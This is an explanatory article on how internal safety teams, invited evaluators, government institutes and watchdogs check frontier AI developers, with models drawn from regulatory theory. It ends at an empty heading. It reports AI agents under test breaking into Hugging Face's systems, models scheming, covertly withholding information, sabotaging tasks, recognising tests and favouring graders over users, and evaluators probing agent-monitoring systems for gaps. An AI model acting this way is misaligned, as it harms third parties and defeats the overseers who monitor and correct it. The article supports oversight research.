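# How internal safety teams, external auditors and civil society can strengthen or weaken each other at AI developers

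## The people inside and outside an AI developer who check its safety

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have internal safety teams that investigate how those models could cause harm and try to reduce the danger. These teams know more about the models than almost anyone outside the company, but they work for executives who can overrule them. Outsiders investigate the same risks. They include research organisations that the company invites to test its models, government institutes, commercial auditors, and the journalists, academics and campaigners who need no invitation. Outsiders don't take orders from the company's executives, but they usually see far less information than the internal team does.

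Outside testing of AI models is only a few years old. OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. Outside testing became a political subject in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

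### What an internal safety team does, and who can overrule it

Several teams at OpenAI share the safety work. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the Paris AI summit that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how models behave after public release, act against misuse, and share what they learn with the safety teams that work on earlier stages. The company has a separate Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI made a preparedness team responsible for testing for and forecasting these risks, running safety drills, and working with another team to arrange third-party audits.

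That team could only advise. Under the plan Bloomberg described, the team would send a monthly report to a new Safety Advisory Group, which would send recommendations to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps this arrangement. The advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership makes the final decision and "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI says the group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections.

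The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, and the 2025 framework did not name them, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the board committee, and Altman no longer belongs to it. On paper, a researcher's warning passes through colleagues and executives before it reaches anyone who does not answer to the chief executive.

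Executives also decide how the safety staff are organised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In August the company announced it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). No outsider could have halted that work, which shows how much safety staff can do when leadership supports them.

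An internal team's position looks weaker when it disagrees with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the case of Google, which dismissed researchers from an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans.

Many large companies also have internal auditors. They are employees, but they report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, so the managers whose work they examine do not control what the board hears. While safety researchers study whether a model is dangerous, internal auditors check whether the company tested it as its own rules require, whether the right person signed off, and, some months later, whether managers fixed the problems the audit found.

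Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* places assessors on a scale of independence. The people who build a system are the least independent, and people with no contractual relationship to the company are the most. Outsiders who work under contract and face limits on what they may share are in the middle. An internal audit team can also reach the middle, so it may be about as independent as a hired outsider, even when a company presents the word "external" as a guarantee.

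### First-party, second-party and third-party review

Auditors have older names for some of these differences. An audit compares what a company does or claims with stated criteria, and Raji and colleagues set out the usual classification by who does the comparing:

- In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. Most of what an internal safety team does belongs here.
- In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner does the checking, or hires someone to do it. A city that tests a facial recognition system for bias before buying it is an example.
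- In a third-party audit, a supposedly independent body does the work, typically against standards that exist beforehand. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

The Myanmar example also shows how little can be inferred from the label, since Facebook picked the auditor. Raji and colleagues therefore draw the line differently, classing oversight as internal whenever the people doing it are employed by the company or have a contract with it. The organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 carry out internal oversight by that test, though OpenAI calls them independent. Calling an AI developer's evaluator "external" normally means only that the evaluator's staff work for another organisation.

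*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors by who selects and pays them: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. This is probably the more useful division for AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

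### Evaluators who come by invitation

The best-known invited evaluator grew out of Beth Barnes's resignation from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years working there on safety and forecasting. She gave TIME two reasons for leaving. She thought a neutral third party should be developing tests for dangerous capabilities. She had also been one of the company's most openly critical employees, and felt she would be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety practices from outside.

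METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a one-person project at the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became an independent non-profit in December 2023. It first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to copy itself. It has since moved from testing models towards examining companies. During 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the developer argues how dangerous it believes its models are and why its safeguards suffice. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

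In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR's founder, Barnes, had left OpenAI so that she could speak freely, but some METR staff now work inside another developer, with that developer's consent. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR. It is impossible to know whether Barnes achieved more from outside OpenAI than she would have by staying. But METR could publish its reviews under its own name, which an OpenAI employee could not have done without the company's permission.

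Anthropic's reason for inviting METR in is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators read it and publish reasoned conclusions, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names METR and three others:

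- Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or work covertly against their developers. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation by its models.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. It will analyse models during training, and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, though it will publish findings too. That puts it closer to a contractor than the other three.

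SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, has a smaller role. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. It also tested OpenAI's Astra model before release. NPR found that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for the testing, but SecureBio got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

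Until recently, external evaluators normally ran short tests on a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. The argument serves Apollo's interest, since Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The Hugging Face break-in still supports the argument, because the attack came from agents being tested inside OpenAI.

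### Governments, commercial auditors and watchdogs

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), do comparable tests at public expense. In questionnaire answers reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both, along with METR and Apollo, as outside testers it had worked with. It said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

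Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification and medical software. They found that public bodies were most involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. Advanced AI fits that description, so they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests. Their study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work, so it supports the recommendation less strongly than the number of cases might suggest.

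Commercial auditors sell their services and may have other business with the developers they check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to test models and check whether they behave as intended. NPR reported that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, to promote business use of its AI tools. A client can also shape what the public learns from an audit. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue. HireVue mediated the publication of that audit, and conflicting accounts of its findings followed.

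Watchdogs scrutinise companies that have neither invited nor paid them. Their work is not conventionally considered auditing, but Raji and colleagues credit it with some of the most striking findings of harm from algorithms. One example is Gender Shades, an audit of facial recognition by the Algorithmic Justice League. Before it appeared, the US standards agency NIST had regularly tested such systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and had missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

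Outsiders could test facial recognition products directly. Much of what worries people about AI developers happens before release, when a watchdog has to rely on documents and on what people will say. When OpenAI named its four assessors, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized the company's power to approve the assessors' staff and to choose whom they may interview. The magazine is not a neutral party, since its publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. Both critics could draw on terms that the assessors had published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with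 OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like", the standard that Altman had promised in September.

The table sets the usual position of each group side by side. Individual agreements differ, most of all for invited evaluators.

| Who | What it can see | What it can say publicly | Who pays it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Unreleased models, training data, internal messages, colleagues | What the company clears | The developer | Nothing alone; it recommends and leadership decides |
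| Internal audit function | Records and staff, under a mandate from the board | Normally nothing; its reports go to the board | The developer | Answers from managers, with the board's backing |
| Invited external evaluator | What its agreement grants, from a few days with one model to employee-like access | Its findings after the company's redactions (passages it removes); some need approval to publish | Varies: METR takes no fee from developers, nor does Transluce for its OpenAI pilot | Nothing; it can report what the company refused |
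| Government institute (UK AISI, US CAISI) | Models and documents that developers agree to share | Its findings, within the limits of its agreements | Taxpayers | Very little; testing rests on the developer's consent |
| Commercial auditor | What the client opens to it | What its contract allows | Usually the company it examines | Nothing; it can decline to endorse the client's claims |
| Watchdog | Released models, published documents, leaks, court filings | Whatever the law allows | Donors, readers, universities | Nothing directly; it can prompt lawsuits and official inquiries |

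The last column is nearly empty because no law yet requires a developer to accept outside evaluation. NPR notes that the EU's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Courts can compel developers, but lawsuits like the one California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents come after the harm.

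Short of that, the people in the table have only leverage, the ability to create consequences for a company that ignores a safety problem. A safety researcher can resign, an evaluator can publish a refusal, and a journalist can publicize either. Each of these acts has more effect with help from the others, since few people hear about a resignation unless a journalist reports it, and the journalist needs a source who knows what happened. Can these groups increase each other's influence, and what prevents them from doing so?

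## When insiders and outsiders make each other stronger

A manager at an AI developer can ignore safety staff or outsiders at little risk when each group acts alone. Ignoring them is harder when they cooperate, because staff can tell outsiders where to look and outsiders can make inaction riskier.

Suppose a safety researcher finds that the software monitoring her company's AI agents misses some of what they do. Her manager leaves the gap open because he thinks a repair would delay a release. Meanwhile, an external evaluator is reviewing the monitoring system under an agreement that lets employees talk to the evaluator, and the researcher suggests which logs to ask for. The evaluator reads the logs, confirms the gap independently, and tells the company that its published review will describe it. The manager already knew about the gap, but now he has to either repair it before the review comes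 out or explain to the board and to journalists why he did not.

The division of labour between insiders and outsiders isn't strict. Outsiders sometimes find things that insiders missed, as METR did at Anthropic, and employees can put pressure on a company by resigning.

### A simple model of the manager's choice

A small model makes this reasoning easier to check. It is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. A company fixes a problem if

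C < p × L

where C is the cost of the fix, p is the chance that outsiders learn of the problem, and L is the loss to the company if they do. The table assumes that the fix costs 10.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | Does the company fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders and outsiders work separately | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | No |
| Outsiders become twice as likely to find out | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Outsiders can do twice as much damage | 0.1 | 80 | 8 | No |
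| Both changes happen | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | Yes |
| Both happen, but the company becomes more secretive | 0.1 | 80 | 8 | No |

Each improvement has a larger effect when the other has also been made. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 4 to the company's expected loss when L is 40, and 8 when L is 80. A campaign could also bring the expected loss to 16 without help from employees by raising L from 40 to 160, but it is probably easier for two groups to double one number each than for one group to quadruple its own.

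In the last row, the campaign has raised L, but the company has become more careful about what it lets people see in response to the pressure, and the problem remains unfixed. The company might restrict internal documents, keep evaluators away from staff, or stop running tests whose results could leak.

The model's comparison has long been used in the study of corporate crime. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) cites the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who assumed that firms weigh the cost of obeying a rule against the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught. They showed that a stricter rule can make overall performance worse, because obeying it costs more while the expected penalty stays about the same, so more firms risk breaking it. In the example above, outsiders who insist on a fix costing 20 instead of 10 get nothing, even when they work with insiders.

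Braithwaite also cites Allied Chemical, which made about $600,000 a year from a chemical called Kepone. Illegally dumping Kepone into the James River eventually cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary restitution. On those figures, even giving up the product entirely would have been cheaper than dumping once the chance of being caught passed 2 per cent a year.

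Allied carried on dumping for a reason the model leaves out, because it treats a company as a single decision-maker. According to Braithwaite, Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. The managers who knew about the dumping had not told the person with the most to lose from it. For p × L to influence a decision, the warning has to reach somebody who would suffer the loss and can order the fix.

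The loss also has to be one that outsiders would actually inflict. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that firms pay little attention to a maximum penalty that a regulator could never get away with using. They take more notice of a regulator with a range of penalties, from mild to severe, because it is likely to have one that fits the offence. An external evaluator whose only sanction is to leave is like a regulator with only one enormous fine. Leaving would end its own access, so the company may reasonably expect it to stay. An evaluator that can also record a refusal in its report, or tell the board, has milder sanctions to use first.

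### Making it costly to overrule the safety team

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, wanted to use what company insiders know without trusting companies to act on it. He and his colleague Brent Fisse had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and he had come to think that good internal inspectors find more than government ones. At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the company's headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

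Colleagues also tell internal inspectors more than outside ones. An American drug executive said that his company instructs staff to answer only what government inspectors ask, whereas its own compliance staff "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer". In another company, a medical director suspected that a scientist who should have run 100 trials had run 10 and invented the other 90. The director could quietly check how many animals the scientist had taken from the store and how much of the drug he had used. A government investigator asking the same questions might have alerted the scientist, who could then have poured away enough of the drug to match 100 trials.

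Companies that are good at finding problems may still choose to leave them alone. Braithwaite thought that voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost a company money, those that cost nothing to stop, and a few whose correction would pay off later. Managers would commonly ignore advice that went further. He proposed a system, which he named enforced self-regulation, to change that:

1. Each company writes safety rules to suit its own business. A regulator approves them or sends them back, and citizens' groups can comment.
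2. The company pays for an internal compliance group, independent of the managers it checks, to enforce the rules.
3. The regulator audits this group to see whether it is independent and tough enough, and carries out occasional inspections of its own.
4. If managers refuse to correct a violation or to discipline those responsible, the head of the compliance group must tell the regulator. Staying silent is a crime.
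5. The regulator can prosecute the company for breaking the rules it wrote.

The duty to report gives the compliance group its power. Braithwaite expected that executives would nearly always rather accept the group's advice than face an investigation and bad publicity after rejecting it. The duty should also make the head of the group harder to blame for reporting, since everyone in the company would know that the law required it.

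Under this system the regulator does not see the group's routine reports. Braithwaite drew on the American experience with 1978 rules that required drug-testing laboratories to have quality assurance units. Companies objected that these units would write less frankly if officials could read their reports and consumer groups could then obtain them under freedom of information law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this and agreed not to ask for the reports routinely. Braithwaite's version is stricter because a company keeps its reports secret only as long as it follows the group's advice, and the regulator can still prosecute violations it discovers itself.

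This partly addresses the last row of the table. If outsiders can read everything, employees may stop writing things down, and p falls. Under Braithwaite's rule, outsiders hear about relatively few problems, but they do hear about the ones management has refused to fix.

Under Braithwaite's rule, the head of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have to tell a regulator whenever leadership rejected a recommendation. OpenAI's arrangements do not include this step. A developer could agree to send the same reports to an embedded evaluator without waiting for a new law, but it could also cancel the agreement when the reports became awkward. Braithwaite mentions a weaker option, in which the compliance group reports to the board or to a committee of outside directors.

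Braithwaite also found a version inside some American drug companies. The head of quality control decided in writing whether to accept each batch of a drug, and only the company's president could overrule the decision, also in writing. Braithwaite reasoned that no sensible president would risk responsibility for injured customers to save one batch. This reasoning is less reassuring at an AI developer, where the chief executive may have more to lose than one batch of pills. The disputed product may be the company's most important model, and delaying its release may lose customers to a competitor.

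No industry was using the complete system when Braithwaite wrote, so he could point only to parts of it, such as the American mines where designated miners checked for hazards before each shift and regularly recorded serious violations in a book that government inspectors read. Much of his other evidence is what executives told him in confidence. These accounts are good evidence that internal inspectors can know more than outsiders, but they cannot show how often companies would have behaved better under a reporting duty.

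### Giving outsiders a place in the negotiation

Enforced self-regulation fails if the regulator receives a report and does nothing. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) asked how a regulator could work closely with a company without coming to serve it. They proposed adding a third party, a public interest group with rights of its own.

They began with a game between a regulator and a polluting firm, which they borrowed from the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can try honestly to cut its sulphur pollution, or it can evade the purpose of the rules. The regulator can be flexible about technical violations or enforce every rule to the letter. Each cell of the table gives the amount of sulphur removed and the cost to the firm.

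| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firm | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Evasive firm | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, whatever the other side does. If they meet only once, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, they can solve this by cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other did last time. With these numbers, cooperation can last if both sides value the next meeting more than half as much as the present one.

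A long relationship also gives the firm time to win the regulator over. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies than prosecute them when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors visited regularly, and when many inspectors had worked in that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that capture is also more likely in these conditions. An embedded evaluator at an AI developer works in much the same conditions. It sees one or two companies in one industry every day, and may employ people who used to work for a developer.

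Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture with a number, α, for how much weight the regulator gives to the firm's interests:

captured payoff = (1 − α) × regulator's payoff + α × firm's payoff

If every $1 million the firm saves in the sulphur example counts as much as 25 tons of sulphur, both sides' payoffs run from 50 to 125. When the firm cheats, a strict response gives both sides 75. If the regulator looks away instead, it gets 50 and the firm gets 125. A regulator with α = 0.2 values looking away at 65, which is less than 75, so it punishes the firm, while one with α = 0.4 values it at 80 and lets the firm cheat. The regulator switches from punishing to looking away when α passes one third.

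A public interest group can reverse that decision by punishing the regulator. If public criticism for looking away would lower the captured regulator's payoff by more than 5, enforcement becomes the better choice again. Critics did roughly this in November 2026 when they objected to the terms OpenAI's assessors had accepted. An evaluator that expects such criticism has a reason to refuse bad terms and can cite it when negotiating.

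Ayres and Braithwaite don't want to eliminate capture. A regulator that cares only about sulphur has a reason to keep making demands of an honest firm, because strictness brings in 125 tons instead of 100. A regulator with α = 0.4 takes the firm's costs into account, values those extra demands at only 95, and leaves the honest firm alone. The same regulator can be lenient with honest firms and strict with cheats if a public interest group is watching. An evaluator who understands a developer's practical difficulties may therefore be more useful than one who does not, as long as somebody else would notice if sympathy stopped the evaluator from speaking up.

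To do this, the group needs the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and to sue or prosecute under the same law. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is a workplace with a trade union. Elected safety representatives accompany the government inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, receive the report, and can take enforcement action themselves if the inspector fails to. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. Watchdogs that scrutinise AI developers have none of these rights, though embedded evaluators have some access to information, by invitation.

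Ayres and Braithwaite add that legal rights are no use to a group with no power and no technical knowledge. Companies can also capture the public interest group. An overseer added to watch the group could be captured too, so they suggest letting rival groups see what deals the current one has made and compete to replace it.

A group can have some effect on a committee without joining it. An Australian consumer federation had people on only about 50 technical standards committees at any time. It sometimes declined an invitation but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might join later. Watchdogs with few staff could do something similar with AI developers by reading what evaluators publish and intervening when something looks wrong.

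Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as "purely theoretical". Their game shows that a third party could keep a regulator honest under certain assumptions, but we would need empirical evidence to know how often this happens.

### Insiders who open the door

Some of that evidence comes from Jonathan Fox, a political scientist at American University. He studies officials who deliberately help outsiders put pressure on the officials' own governments. In 1979, officials in Mexico's authoritarian government set up a network of village food stores for the rural poor. They also organised councils of villagers to oversee the deliveries, partly because some of the organisers wanted help stopping corrupt officials and local bosses from diverting the food. About a third of the 300 regional councils became independent of the government. Just over a decade later, the councils' allies in congress blocked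 a Finance Ministry plan to abolish the stores.

Fox called this a sandwich strategy, because reformist officials above and citizens below put pressure on the vested interests between them. The officials gain allies against opponents in their own institution without giving up power. A head of safety who invites evaluators into an AI developer may have the same motive, since a published finding can help the safety team win an argument it keeps losing in private.

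Fox, Robinson and Hossain (2023), in *Pathways towards power shifts*, looked for similar attempts across Latin America, Asia and Africa. They considered about 75 and kept 19 in which officials had taken practical steps to make it safer or easier for excluded groups to organise. Promises and consultations on paper did not count. In 12 of the 19, the excluded groups or their allies in government gained some lasting influence.

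The successes differed from the failures in how much the officials had done. All 12 successes, but none of the seven failures, began with what the researchers judged an intensive opening, such as money and field staff for local organisations, or real authority to oversee a programme. Citizens also responded on a large scale in ten of the successes. All seven failures met serious obstruction, as did five of the successes, where the alliance won despite it. Having a reformer inside the government was necessary but not sufficient, since all 12 successes had one and so did four of the failures.

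In one failure that resembles a leak from an AI developer, Chinese environmental officials told the press about plans for a toxic industrial plant in Xiamen. A large street protest followed, and the government moved the plant. But protests elsewhere did not get the same result, and the officials' most senior ally lost power. The public was no better placed to win the next dispute, so Fox and colleagues counted the case as one without a lasting shift.

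In the Philippines, education officials invited civic groups to monitor the purchase and delivery of school textbooks. The monitoring reduced losses and, at its peak, reached 80 per cent of school districts. Then a corruption scandal led the senior officials who supported the campaign to leave the government, and their departure blocked it. Reformers lost power in 12 of the 19 cases, often after an election. An evaluator whose access depends on one sympathetic executive should expect to lose it when that executive leaves, and should try to get terms that bind the executive's successor.

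These counts do not mean that cooperation works 12 times out of 19, because Fox and colleagues sought out unusual cases and acknowledge that nobody knows how representative the sample is. The same researchers used the same case histories to judge how intensive each opening was and whether power had shifted, so the perfect match between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The cases also concern governments and poor citizens, and a company can remove a troublesome insider more easily than a government can remove a village council.

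The sandwich picture is also limited, as the researchers recognised, because opposition often came from rival agencies or powerful interests outside the government rather than from the middle. In a company, the chief executive may resist a safety measure. An alliance between safety staff and outsiders then needs support from the board or from an authority outside the company.

Wider research on citizen oversight also suggests that information alone often achieves little. *Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015) reviewed evaluations of projects that tried to improve public services by giving citizens a voice, and found mixed results. Fox was more hopeful about projects that helped citizens organise and also strengthened the government's ability to respond: "Voice needs teeth to have bite – but teeth may not bite without voice." Carnegie Endowment (2014) makes a related point about reform in developing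 countries, where public demands achieve little if the state is not capable of meeting them. Similarly, campaigners may persuade a developer that has lost its best safety staff to promise a fix that nobody left in the company knows how to make.

### When outside review weakens safety work inside

Outside review can also make a company less careful. A senior drug executive in Australia told Braithwaite in an interview that it was the health department's job, not the company's, to work out whether a company had cheated on its research results. An American executive admitted to him that when his colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes sent it to the FDA and let the agency decide.

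The same could happen at an AI developer that cuts its own testing because METR or Apollo Research will be testing too. The model shows why this would hurt outsiders as well. Suppose the internal team finds half of all serious problems and outsiders learn of 40 per cent of what it finds, so p is 0.2. If the company shrinks the team until it finds only a quarter, p falls to 0.1. With L at 80, the expected loss drops from 16 to 8, so the company stops making repairs that cost 10.

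Two executives' remarks cannot show how common this is. The danger probably depends on what the outsiders do. An evaluator that runs tests on the company's behalf gives the company an excuse to run fewer itself. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI avoids some of this danger because it reviews the company's own tests, and a competent review should show if those tests got worse.

Managers can also use a review as cover. Braithwaite describes companies that happily gave regulators incomplete facts and, once they had approval, treated the matter as settled. For AI developers, this is the most direct way to safety-wash, which means using the appearance of outside review to gain unearned trust. Someone who hears only that SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model doesn't know how little time SecureBio had, so they can't tell how much the test should reassure them.

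The insiders may suffer most. If outsiders keep finding the right documents, managers will wonder who is helping them, and colleagues may stop confiding in the safety team. Some resentment exists even without outsiders. The production manager of a drug company's Guatemalan subsidiary told Braithwaite that the quality auditors from headquarters were "a pain in the ass". Braithwaite warned that executives who cannot sack compliance staff may still cut their budgets, refuse their travel requests or give them bad offices. But he also said he had seen many tough compliance groups win arguments against executives who put profit first. That is somewhat reassuring, but most of those groups were checking products under laws that already threatened the company with penalties, and AI safety teams have much less legal backing.

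Outsiders can make matters worse by treating honest companies like dishonest ones. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays. It praised the employee who discovered them, told the FDA, and recalled 1.2 million bottles. The FDA then issued a press release that, according to the executives, gave the impression the agency had found the problem and forced the recall. They told Braithwaite they felt terribly discouraged. If a company loses as much by reporting a problem as by being caught hiding it, hiding becomes more attractive, because a hidden problem may never come out. A watchdog that wants companies to be open should criticise a disclosed problem less harshly than a concealed one.

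### Conditions for cooperation to work

The theories and cases suggest that cooperation is likely to improve safety when five conditions hold:

- **Access:** outsiders can see the models, records and people that would reveal a serious problem, while there is still time to fix it.
- **Independence:** the company cannot reward or punish evaluators for their conclusions, and others are watching for signs of capture.
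- **Freedom to publish:** evaluators can report bad findings, and refusals to cooperate, without the company's permission.
- **Protected contact:** employees can speak to outsiders without risking their careers, and the company cannot easily work out who said what.
- **Someone able to compel a response:** a board, regulator or court can make managers fix the problem or justify their refusal.

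## Agreeing what outside evaluators may see

Before starting work, an external evaluator must agree with the developer which models, records and people it may see, and for how long. The agreement limits what the evaluator can discover. If it can only send questions to a finished model, it may find that the model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but the model's answers won't show whether the developer's monitoring software covers every agent working inside the company.

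Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two ideas under discussion in October 2026 were to have employees observe evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Both could protect secrets but weaken the review. Employees are likely to say less when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company will find it harder to tell which of its practices are unusual.

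### Why testing a model's answers misses risks

For years most outside testers had only black-box access, which means that they could send a model requests and read its answers. In January 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that this was too little. They described two further kinds of access:

- White-box access lets auditors study and alter the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes while producing an answer. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, to find out how easily its safeguards come off.
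- Outside-the-box access gives auditors information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. It helps them decide which tests are worth running.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, since finding no problems means less when the auditor could see less. Their case rests on existing technical research, not on an experiment in which two teams audited the same model with different access, so it is hard to say how much more auditors find when they have greater access.

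Black-box tests are especially poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any sabotage, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance. If the company's own agents carry out a million tasks a week, each week's logs will contain about 100 cases of sabotage. An evaluator with access to those logs and a good way to search them may find the problem sooner than one who runs tests.

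More tests help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, which means pretending to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing something else. Covert actions, in which the model withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that models were getting better at recognising tests, which may have affected the result. Someone who reads only the model's answers can't tell how much of the fall came from greater honesty rather than from the model recognising that it was being tested.

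Evaluators can learn more by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to this reasoning before it released GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they could then spot scheming or deliberate underperformance that might not have been visible elsewhere. This works only while models write down what they are really doing. In its current pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is examining, among other questions, whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all.

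Another reason Apollo Research gives for wanting evaluators inside companies is that models may recognize when they are being tested. An embedded evaluator can partly get around this problem by looking at what models did during ordinary work, when they had less reason to suspect a test.

### Models and checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. An evaluator who can compare several checkpoints can find out when a behaviour began and whether it is getting worse. Apollo and OpenAI compared checkpoints in earlier joint research on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, as the training went on, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over the user's instructions. An evaluator with only the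 final checkpoint would have seen this preference without being able to tell that it had grown during training.

The evaluator also needs access to the version that people will use. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023, it could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the version that OpenAI later released. It thought it would need both kinds of access to judge the released model's dangerous abilities reliably. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it was giving testers release candidates.

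Some tests require a model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI let outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology test GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses to help with an attack may be incapable of helping, or it may be capable but well trained to refuse. An evaluator who tests only the protected version may not be able to tell which is true. The difference matters because a capable model is more dangerous if somebody steals the weights or finds a way around the refusals.

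Evaluators who see only the models a company plans to release will miss others that its employees already use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. METR could then study the risk from agents working inside the companies, whether or not the companies planned to release those models.

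### Training data and code

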